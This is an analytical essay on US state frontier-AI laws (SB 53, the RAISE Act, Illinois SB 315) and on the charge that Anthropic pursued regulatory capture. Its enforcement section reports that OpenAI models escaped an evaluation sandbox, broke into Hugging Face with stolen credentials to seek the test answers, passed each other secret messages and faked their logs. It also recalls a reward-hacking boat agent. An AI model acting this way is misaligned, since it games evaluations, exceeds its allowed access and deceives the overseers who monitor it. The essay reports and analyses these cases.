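Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the amendments that removed the audits. It argued that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed, naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. It said that without a law, companies could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete.

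The announcement also praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". This is a harsh description of SB 1047, which mostly let developers choose their tests, as Amodei had told Newsom.

Anthropic wanted three later improvements. It worried that a threshold based on computing power could miss some dangerous models, it thought developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and it wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. The legislature had just taken that power away from the Attorney General. Anthropic didn't list audits among the improvements, although it described the working group's approach as "trust but verify".

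Most of the organized industry was less enthusiastic. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. In a joint letter, these last three groups objected that:

- a small company could build a dangerous model and escape the law because of its low revenue;
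- developers might have to answer for models that someone else had modified;
- quarterly reports about internal models could leak to criminals or foreign governments;
- a $1 million penalty was excessive for a paperwork error, and companies should have 60 days to correct violations.

The first objection has some merit. The working group had also warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, using the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. But like Newsom's similar complaint about SB 1047, it is an argument for covering more companies, and the groups did not propose extending the same duties to them. The complaint about paperwork is weaker, because $1 million is a maximum and the court has to consider how serious the violation was.

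In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer instead asked Newsom to treat compliance with federal or international safety frameworks as compliance with state law. The signed law does this only for incident reporting, and only for federal rules at least as strict as California's. A company that follows the European Code still has to meet California's requirements separately.

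### Anthropic's two frameworks

In December 2025 Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it uses to comply with SB 53 and other legal requirements. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. It sorts models into tiers by capability, and explains Anthropic's safeguards and how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents.

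The Responsible Scaling Policy remained a separate, voluntary document. Anthropic described it as its view of what best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. Keeping the policy separate lets the company make ambitious promises without risking a penalty every time it falls short. It also means that California probably cannot enforce the industry's most famous safety policy.

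Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late in 2024. The state could probably seek a penalty for another such delay only if the deadline was in the compliance framework. The Attorney General might argue that the voluntary policy also meets the law's definition of a frontier AI framework, which is "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk. But Anthropic has clearly designated the compliance framework for that purpose. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is broader and should cover false claims about the voluntary policy.

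There is reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that the law kept companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven developers' safety frameworks and checked whether each company's own account of the revision identified the changes. The accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and did not identify 30% at all. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies were less open about these, failing to clearly identify 70% of them, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

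Many of these revisions predate SB 53, so they aren't evidence of the law's effect. The coding is also questionable because a Claude model did the first pass and no person other than Zhu checked it independently. But Zhu's main legal point doesn't depend on the statistics. California requires a company to justify a revision but not to list the changes, so a company can give a plausible reason for the new version without mentioning that it removed a test.

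Anthropic is more open than most companies about its voluntary policy, and has published a marked-up comparison with every revision since version 2.2. It has been less open about its SB 53 compliance framework, which has legal force. By July 2026 the framework was in its fourth version. Its changelog listed the changes, but Anthropic had removed the three earlier texts from its portal, so readers could not check the changelog against them there. SB 53 doesn't require companies to keep old versions available. Anthropic's own outline for a federal law would have required developers to keep them for five years, though not necessarily in public.

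### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. It was stronger than SB 53. According to Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025), the bill would have prohibited the release of models that posed a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to San Francisco Public Press, companies would have had to report some incidents that had only the potential for serious harm.

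Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticized the bill that month. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reports that he found some key definitions too broad or unclear and called the bill "a real risk to smaller companies".

Alex Bores, the Democratic assemblymember who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, defended the 72-hour deadline. He said the financial industry had the same deadline for cyber incidents, and that a short initial report would be enough. He also said that enforcement by the attorney general would be "effectively toothless" if companies first had a right to correct violations. A few weeks later, Anthropic's federal outline proposed that form of enforcement, with 30 days for corrections.

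Clark's worry about smaller companies seems exaggerated. The bill targeted models that cost more than $100 million to train (*As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul's signature*, 2025), and few small companies can afford one. But it also covered some models derived from the largest ones, so it might have applied to companies with less money. His complaint about unclear definitions is harder to dismiss, because a ban on releasing dangerous models depends heavily on what counts as dangerous.

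Some AI safety advocates accused Anthropic of opposing and misrepresenting the bill. Clark published criticisms of it but, unlike the Computer & Communications Industry Association, did not ask for a veto. The timing was still awkward for the bill's supporters, because Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign and the industry could point out that even a company known for wanting regulation had doubts about this version.

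The bill then went unsigned for six months while its opponents campaigned. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that one industry group had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York that year. Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw this as an advantage because developers would face similar rules in both states.

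The harmonization removed much of what had made New York's bill stronger. It dropped an audit requirement after negotiations that *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) described as lasting months and heavily influenced by industry. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. New York did keep the 72-hour deadline, and has opened registration for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

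### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois restored the independent audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Every large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance each year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The law sets detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

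| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as signed | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Revenue of a large developer | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

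The penalties in the Illinois column come from Latham & Watkins (2026), which also finds no equivalent of Illinois's audit in the other two states. Springfield Business Journal reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough, but the law firms' accounts better match the reported changes to the New York bill.

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported Illinois's SB 315. Anthropic's state and local government team told StateScoop that the law was the first to combine transparency with "independent verification". Two years earlier, Amodei had complained to Newsom about the audits in SB 1047. Anthropic's position did change, but the Illinois audits are also milder, because they check whether a company is meeting its own commitments rather than whether it is taking reasonable care, as SB 1047's would have.

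TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. This concern is reasonable for vague frameworks, because an auditor has little to check a promise of "appropriate measures" against. If a company instead promises to run a particular test within a particular month, the auditor only has to find out whether it did.

The same feature limits the audits, which check whether a company followed its own framework. If the framework promises only a short quiz to test for biological weapons risk, an auditor could truthfully report that a company that ran the quiz had complied. An audit would reveal that a company had skipped its tests or misreported the results, which California can discover only through luck, journalists or a whistleblower. But it would miss a badly chosen test unless the auditor also criticized the framework itself.

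### Do these laws only freeze existing practice?

Anthropic's endorsement and SB 53's preamble are both good evidence for the charge that these laws mostly record what leading companies already did. The preamble states that the major developers had already established published frameworks as an industry best practice. Twelve developers had such policies by December 2025, before any of the three state laws took effect.

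But some companies didn't follow their own policies. According to Drew in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and broke it almost immediately by releasing a coding model. At the time, this broke only the company's own rules, but since January 2026 the same conduct could lead to a penalty. Zhu also found that xAI had revised its framework four times without publishing any account of the changes. California law now requires at least a justification for a material change.

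SB 53 also gave the state information that voluntary policies didn't guarantee, through the confidential summaries on internal models and the protected channel for employees. Because the summaries are confidential, outsiders can't tell how useful they have been. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General must publish yearly reports on incidents and whistleblowers, but the information in them will be anonymized and aggregated.

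The charge also gives the law too much credit, because nothing prevents companies from lowering their standards. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. Anthropic's rewrite of its voluntary policy took effect less than two months after SB 53 did. The law could require companies to explain changes to their legal frameworks, but not to keep their earlier promises.

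### Enforcement in 2026

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February, within six weeks of the law taking effect. A watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. Outsiders could now accuse a company of breaking the law by violating its own framework, but only the Attorney General could take the company to court.

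That month, Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability program. His office was already investigating xAI, but the investigation concerned sexually explicit images generated without people's consent, not catastrophic risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) noted that outside checks on whether developers followed their frameworks were still limited, partly because no standardized audits existed.

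A much harder test came in the summer, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their test environment to the outside, reached the internet, and used stolen credentials to break in. OpenAI concluded that they were looking for the answers to the evaluation. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI had linked it to its own models.

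OpenAI didn't have to report any of this to California. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. Mission Local reported that SB 53 also didn't cover later incidents involving Anthropic's and Meta's models.

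The law's exclusion for safety evaluations covers only deception by a model in a test designed to provoke deception. KQED described it too broadly when it said the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which was about hacking. A later investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This behavior looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring.

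To make the incident reportable, however, the state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk, and officials could reasonably disagree about that. Snow testified before the investigators published their findings, so his statement shouldn't settle the question. The investigators also had limited access and, at OpenAI's request, agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded.

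The legislature had contributed to the gap by narrowing the reporting requirement for some kinds of incident to those that caused actual harm. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Newsom's office replied to critics that the law was designed to change as threats evolved.

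Bonta announced an investigation into the hack, but apparently no penalty under SB 53 had been made public by September. The lack of penalties in the first nine months doesn't prove that companies were complying or that the law had failed. Without audits, the state has few ways to check compliance. Even ordinary investigations take time, and confidential reports may have prompted changes that the public can't see.

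On August 24, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI now wanted a tougher law. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a group report published by the Carnegie Endowment, called SB 53 a critical first step but said California should make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents and should strengthen outside assessment of models. One of the report's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had co-led Newsom's working group and has since moved to Anthropic. Another now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

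## The accusation of regulatory capture, October 2025 to 2026

On October 14, 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of promoting too much regulation. He wrote on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he also called it "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. Safety advocates had been accusing Anthropic of nearly the opposite, weakening strong bills.

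### The October exchange

Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had just published a talk he gave at a conference in Berkeley. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are just a pile of clothes or a lampshade. Clark thought that with AI, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature", and he said he was "deeply afraid".

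One reason he gave was that Anthropic's newest model sometimes acted as though it knew it was a tool. Another was that AI systems had begun to write parts of the software used to build their successors. He also recalled an experiment that he and Amodei had described in 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. An AI system playing a boat-racing game drove its boat in circles and set it on fire because this scored more points than finishing the race.

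The talk's policy proposals were mild. Clark wanted the public to force companies to share data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. He named no bill and did not ask for licenses. But one passage fits Sacks's suspicion fairly well. Clark said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and that a transparency regime should already exist when the crisis comes. Someone who distrusts Anthropic could read this as a plan to exploit fear, but a person who expected a crisis and wanted officials to be ready would also say it.

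Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman publicly defended the company, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

Amodei replied a week after Sacks's post without naming him. He cited Vice President JD Vance's view that AI would probably both help and hurt people, and that the aim should be to get as much of the good as possible, and called it wise. He pointed to a $200 million agreement with the Department of War, and said Anthropic had opposed only one provision of Trump's tax and spending bill, the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. He also answered a separate complaint about political bias, and 404 Media covered his answer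 under the headline *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke*. He denied that Anthropic's models were uniquely biased, but conceded that no company's model is fully balanced in every reply.

Amodei said that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

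All three points need some correction. SB 53 exempts smaller frontier developers only from its heavier duties. Anthropic did propose an exemption, but the example threshold it gave in July 2025 was about $100 million in revenue. SB 53 used the same figure that summer, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that the legislature raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. A developer with $300 million in revenue is therefore exempt more because of the bill's opponents than because of Anthropic. Anthropic depends on the start-ups that buy Claude, but it could in principle profit from harming start-ups that compete with it by training their own models.

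### How regulation can serve the companies it regulates

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually get the regulation they want. A rule that raises prices slightly costs each consumer little, so few consumers oppose it, while each producer gains a lot and will pay for lobbyists and campaigns. Control over who may enter the market is especially valuable to existing producers. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938. The equivalent for AI would be a licensing agency that stopped approving new developers.

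Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a subtler method in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company can gain from a rule that makes its own business more expensive, as long as the rule hurts its competitors more and so lets it charge higher prices. Roughly, the company comes out ahead if

price increase × quantity sold > its own extra cost.

Suppose a rule costs Anthropic $5 million a year. In October 2025 Amodei said the company's revenue was running at $7 billion a year. If the rule weakened competition enough for Anthropic to raise its prices by 0.1% without losing customers, the company would earn an extra $7 million a year, $2 million more than the rule costs it.

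But a safety framework costs the same to write whether a developer has a thousand customers or a million. It doesn't make the next customer more expensive to serve, so a competitor that stays in business has little reason to raise its prices. Such a rule helps Anthropic in this way only if it drives a competitor out, keeps one from entering, or slows one down.

Bruce Yandle added a political explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because they could sell without legal competition that day. The Baptists supplied the respectable argument, and the two groups never had to meet. The coalition behind SB 53 looks a bit like this. The bill's registered supporters included labor unions, parents' groups, many AI safety organizations and one frontier developer, Anthropic.

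Yandle's theory helps explain why some laws pass, but it is a poor guide to whether they are good. Closing liquor stores on Sundays might reduce drinking even though bootleggers profit from it.

### What the charge would have to show

Sacks's accusation combines three claims: that Anthropic gains from the rules, that it wants them for that reason, and that they harm smaller rivals. The first can be true even if the other two are false. A company that makes fire doors gains from strict fire codes, but it may also want fewer people to die in fires, and the codes may not hurt smaller door makers.

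Anthropic does gain commercially from SB 53, and it said so openly when it told California legislators that the bill would create "a level playing field". Anthropic was already paying for tests and published reports, so a law that made its competitors do the same would remove a disadvantage. But the law mainly burdens other large developers that spend less on safety, because it requires little of small ones.

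The law was also easy to comply with for companies that already had safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's analysis of events through June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This fits Stigler's theory that regulation tends to serve the industry it regulates. The finding supports the claim that leading developers got rules they could easily follow, but it is weak evidence that the rules kept anyone else out.

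### Which companies the rules would cover

The claim about smaller rivals is the easiest to test, because each text states whom it covers. The SB 1047 figures come from the final bill in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), and the June 2026 figures from the proposal in which Anthropic (2026) asked for mandatory outside evaluation.

| Text | Computing power | Money |
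|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version | More than 10^26 FLOP, or at least 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune a covered model | Training cost above $100 million, or fine-tuning cost above $10 million; no revenue test |
| Anthropic's July 2025 proposal | No figure | Examples only: about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Light duties at any revenue; full duties above $500 million |
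| Anthropic's June 2026 proposal | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than $500 million in annual revenue from AI, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research and development |

This comparison uses three imaginary firms. The first is a start-up with $50 million in revenue, which initially builds its product on another company's model and later spends $120 million of its investors' money to train its own. The second is a fast-growing developer with $450 million in revenue, $700 million in yearly research spending and a model that cost $200 million to train. The third is a large company with $20 billion in revenue from AI. The comparison assumes that all the models they train exceed 10^26 FLOP and that Anthropic's July 2025 examples became the actual thresholds.

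| Firm | SB 1047 | July 2025 proposal | SB 53 | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up using another company's model | None | None | None | None |
| Start-up that trains its own model | Full duties | None | Light duties | None |
| Fast-growing developer | Full duties | Full duties | Light duties now, full duties the year after revenue passes $500 million | None until revenue passes $500 million |
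| Giant | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

The great majority of start-ups are in the first row. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Guide to SB 1047* that, apart from some whistleblower protections, even that bill would not have affected a company unless it trained or expensively modified such a model, or rented out a very large computer cluster. New York's RAISE Act similarly does not count companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

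Only SB 1047 would have imposed its full duties on the start-up that trained its own model. In 2024 Anthropic accepted a training cost of $100 million as the threshold, and Amodei defended the bill's size thresholds to Newsom. Sacks would therefore have had a somewhat better case then. Both of Anthropic's later proposals would exempt this start-up entirely. New York moved in the same direction. Its original bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, according to DLA Piper (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the final law replaced this test with SB 53's revenue threshold.

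Some of SB 53's opponents had complained that it exempted small developers even if their models were dangerous. Their complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that the law was a trap for start-ups.

The June 2026 proposal has a lower threshold for computing power than SB 53, but a company must also exceed a threshold for either AI revenue or AI research spending. A laboratory with no sales would have full duties if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. That is the only kind of start-up the proposal would cover, and it is not small. The proposal counts only revenue from AI. Under SB 53, which counts all revenue, a bank that trained a single frontier model as an experiment could have the same duties as OpenAI.

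### What compliance costs

Published estimates of the work needed to comply are rough. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report to it every quarter. It expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Three trade associations said this was far too low. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, asked three chatbots to estimate the first year's work for one company. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380, and Anthropic's Claude 1,140. Rinehart called all such estimates "heroic" and noted that official ones are also unreliable. A government review of 200 paperwork estimates found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

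AEI's *Why New York's new AI legislation is problematic* used a similar method for the RAISE Act and estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. Rinehart's article gives hourly rates of about $101 for a staff lawyer and $395 for an outside software engineer. At those rates, 2,810 hours would cost about $280,000 to $1.1 million.

The higher figure, $1.1 million, is 2.2% of revenue for the start-up with $50 million in revenue and less than 0.01% for the giant. If the law applies equally to both, the burden is far heavier for the smaller company, as the capture theory predicts. But the start-up faces these costs only if it has trained a frontier model, and $1.1 million is less than 1% of the $120 million it spent on training. A company that can raise $120 million won't abandon its plans over $1.1 million. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the start-up wouldn't have most of these duties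 anyway.

These figures cover the cost of paperwork, but not of testing a model properly, securing its weights, or delaying a release until the tests are done. SB 53 lets developers decide how much of this to do, so they could comply cheaply. The June 2026 proposal would require tests, an outside evaluator and a security program, and complying with it would probably cost many times more.

### Effects that the thresholds don't show

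A rule can harm companies it doesn't cover, or burden some of the companies it covers more than others. Developers of open models are the clearest example. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that regulation should neither favor nor disfavor open models, except where tests showed that they posed more or less risk. SB 53 roughly follows this principle, since it requires open and closed developers to publish the same documents.

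Under the June 2026 proposal, a government agency might be able to make a developer restrict a model already in use, in extreme cases. A closed developer could do this in minutes, but an open one can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Lawyers might therefore advise a large open developer not to release its weights. Withholding them could be justified on safety grounds, because a dangerous open model is harder to contain, but it would also remove some of Claude's cheapest competitors.

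In its June proposal, Anthropic also asks for channels for developers to report "distillation attacks" to the government and to each other. In distillation, a company trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic has a security argument, since the copy may lack the original's safeguards. But imitation is also a major commercial threat to any leading developer, so this item protects established companies more directly than anything in SB 53.

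Investors in exempt companies have some reason to worry that the exemption will end. SB 53's preamble says that models from smaller companies may eventually pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". From 2027, a state department will recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. Anthropic's June proposal would also have an agency review definitions at least annually, and it suggests that a test based on a model's abilities might be added as training dangerous models becomes cheaper. An investor who expects the exemption to end might prefer a company that can already afford to comply. This effect is probably small compared with the cost of computing power, and it would be a poor reason to promise small companies that they will never be regulated.

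SB 53's threshold depends on revenue in the previous calendar year, so a developer that passes $500 million in March has until January to write its framework. Few companies would turn away customers to stay under the threshold and avoid about $1 million in paperwork. But a fast-growing developer may have to prepare quickly. According to Amodei, Anthropic's revenue grew sevenfold in nine months, and at that pace a developer could go from $100 million to $700 million within a year.

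The June 2026 proposal would make crossing the threshold much harder. Within six months of enactment, covered developers would need to start using a qualified independent evaluator, and Anthropic conceded that there was not yet a mature supply of evaluators. The fast-growing developer would have to compete for them with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which can offer evaluators more work and already know them. Anthropic suggested government money or an industry fund to help new evaluators start up. Unless that support came first, a developer just above the threshold could wait for a review while its larger competitors released new models. This is the most plausible way for Anthropic's proposals to harm a smaller rival.

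Anthropic also had most of the required documents before SB 53 existed. This head start is a smaller advantage than it seems, because newcomers can copy the structure of other developers' published policies for free or start from METR's sample framework. Transparency laws help newcomers by requiring leading developers to publish their policies.

Influence over standards is a more lasting advantage. SB 53 requires each large developer to explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". The companies with the most staff and the longest experience will largely form that consensus. If it came to include expensive methods that suited those companies but did little for safety, the methods could burden later entrants without any change in the law. The evidence so far does not show that this has happened.

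### Did Anthropic want the rules for this reason?

Nobody outside the company can observe its motives, but some explanations fit its conduct better than others. Clark was concerned about AI systems that pursue the wrong goal by at least December 2016, more than four years before Anthropic existed, so he did not invent the concern to protect the company's market. People can still hold a belief sincerely and notice that it is good for business.

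Anthropic's lobbying also fits poorly with a strategy of blocking competitors. A company that wants a barrier to entry normally wants a strong agency to enforce it, as the airlines had. In 2024 Anthropic asked California to drop the proposed regulator and most enforcement before harm occurred. In 2025 it wanted Congress to require little more than publication. These requests are the basis of the charge that it weakened stronger bills. Both charges could be true if Anthropic wanted rules light enough for itself but heavy enough to stop others. However, the July 2025 outline was too light to stop anyone who could afford to train a frontier model.

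OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and trade associations representing large technology companies fought SB 53. This is good evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole captured the lawmakers, because other large developers should have welcomed rules that protected them from start-ups. It is weaker evidence against the theory of raising rivals' costs, because Anthropic competes mainly with those developers, and a rule that made them spend as much on safety as it did would help it even if every start-up were exempt. OpenAI later supported the Illinois law and asked California to strengthen SB 53, which makes the industry look less divided than it did in 2025.

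The dispute also hurt Anthropic politically. By early December 2025, Amodei was in Washington meeting administration officials and senators to repair what *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) called strained relations with the White House. Anthropic had a lot to lose because it sells to the federal government, and Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) noted how much of Amodei's October statement was about that work. The quarrel suggests that Anthropic cared about SB 53 for more than short-term profit, though it may not have expected such a strong reaction when it endorsed the bill.

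Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the working group whose report shaped SB 53, later became Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Movement between government and industry is a standard warning sign of capture, because officials may favor a future employer. But the group's June 2025 report recommended more than Anthropic was asking for, so his later job is weak evidence that Anthropic influenced the report. It is still a reason to watch his former colleagues' future advice closely.

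In his statement, Amodei also wanted the United States to keep advanced chips out of Chinese data centers, which is a better example than SB 53 of a policy that would burden rivals. It would raise Chinese developers' costs by far more than SB 53 raises anyone's, and some of those developers compete with Anthropic at much lower prices. Amodei argued for it on grounds of national security and said Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control. As with the safety laws, the commercial benefit doesn't show that the stated reason is false.

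Sacks was a venture capitalist before he joined the White House, so critics could ask the same question about him. The answer would be just as inconclusive, and the rules would affect start-ups in the same way whatever either side wanted.

### The executive order and the campaign money

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In it, he directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge the laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. He also asked Sacks and the White House science adviser to draft a federal framework that would override conflicting state laws.

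The order continued Sacks's argument that states were stifling the AI industry, but it gives little support to his accusation against Anthropic. It cited more than 1,000 state AI bills as a problem, while Anthropic had become known for supporting a handful that dealt with catastrophic risk. Its example of a harmful law was Colorado's, which concerns discrimination by AI systems. A start-up that sells hiring software might well find that law burdensome, but SB 53 wouldn't apply to such a company.

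An executive order can't repeal a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the order, and SB 53 took effect three weeks after it. DLA Piper thought the two laws might influence the federal framework the order called for. If they did, the order would have helped spread the approach that Sacks had attacked.

Stigler's theory also applies to this side of the dispute. Removing state rules offers large benefits to a few companies and spreads the possible harm across the public, which is the pattern he described. Microsoft and Meta had lobbied for the moratorium earlier in 2025. Escaping regulation can be as valuable to an industry as writing it, so if the theory makes Anthropic's support for SB 53 suspicious, it also makes Microsoft and Meta's opposition to state laws suspicious.

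Both sides then spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Clark had complained in his October talk that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI was just a tool. He named nobody, but a political group called Leading the Future had started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group wanted a single, light national standard in place of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

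The donation makes it harder to describe Anthropic as merely answering legislators' questions. It was now paying to help elect people who wanted the kind of laws it had proposed, as Stigler would expect of a company seeking regulation. But the donation would have been a poor investment if the aim was to burden start-ups with paperwork. The $20 million is about eighteen times the highest estimate above of what the RAISE Act would cost one company in its first year, and most start-ups would pay nothing. The donation makes more commercial sense if Anthropic expected a later federal law to be worth much more to it, for example by forcing its largest competitors to slow down and test their models as carefully as Anthropic says it tests its own. It also makes sense if Anthropic's leaders believe what Clark said in Berkeley.

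## The rewritten scaling policy and the June 2026 proposal

In February 2026, the month it announced its $20 million donation, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. It had concluded that the strictest precautions would work only if every leading developer took them. In June it proposed a law to make them all do so, with compulsory outside evaluation and several options for blocking dangerous models.

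### What Anthropic still promises on its own

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do, alongside what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Ability that triggers the threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
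| Helping expert-backed teams make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security near RAND's Level 4 |
| Sabotage by models with wide access to sensitive systems | Report on the models' abilities and behavior, the monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the models won't carry out such sabotage |
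| Automating or greatly accelerating the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test alignment, and publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

RAND's Level 4 is a standard meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing model weights. GovAI points out that Anthropic itself committed to the standard under the old policy and now only recommends it for the industry. Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

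The rewrite also added two kinds of public document. One is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to assess how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the danger. Anthropic promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk because of rivals' models. If that comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Outside review is compulsory only when a report both covers a model that crosses the last threshold in the table and omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review.

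The second document is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but not "hard commitments". Anthropic's (2026) change log shows that the company postponed one security target from May to September and, in October, retired its goal on keeping Claude's behavior in line with its published principles. Outsiders can see when Anthropic delays or drops a goal, but the company faces no penalty for doing so.

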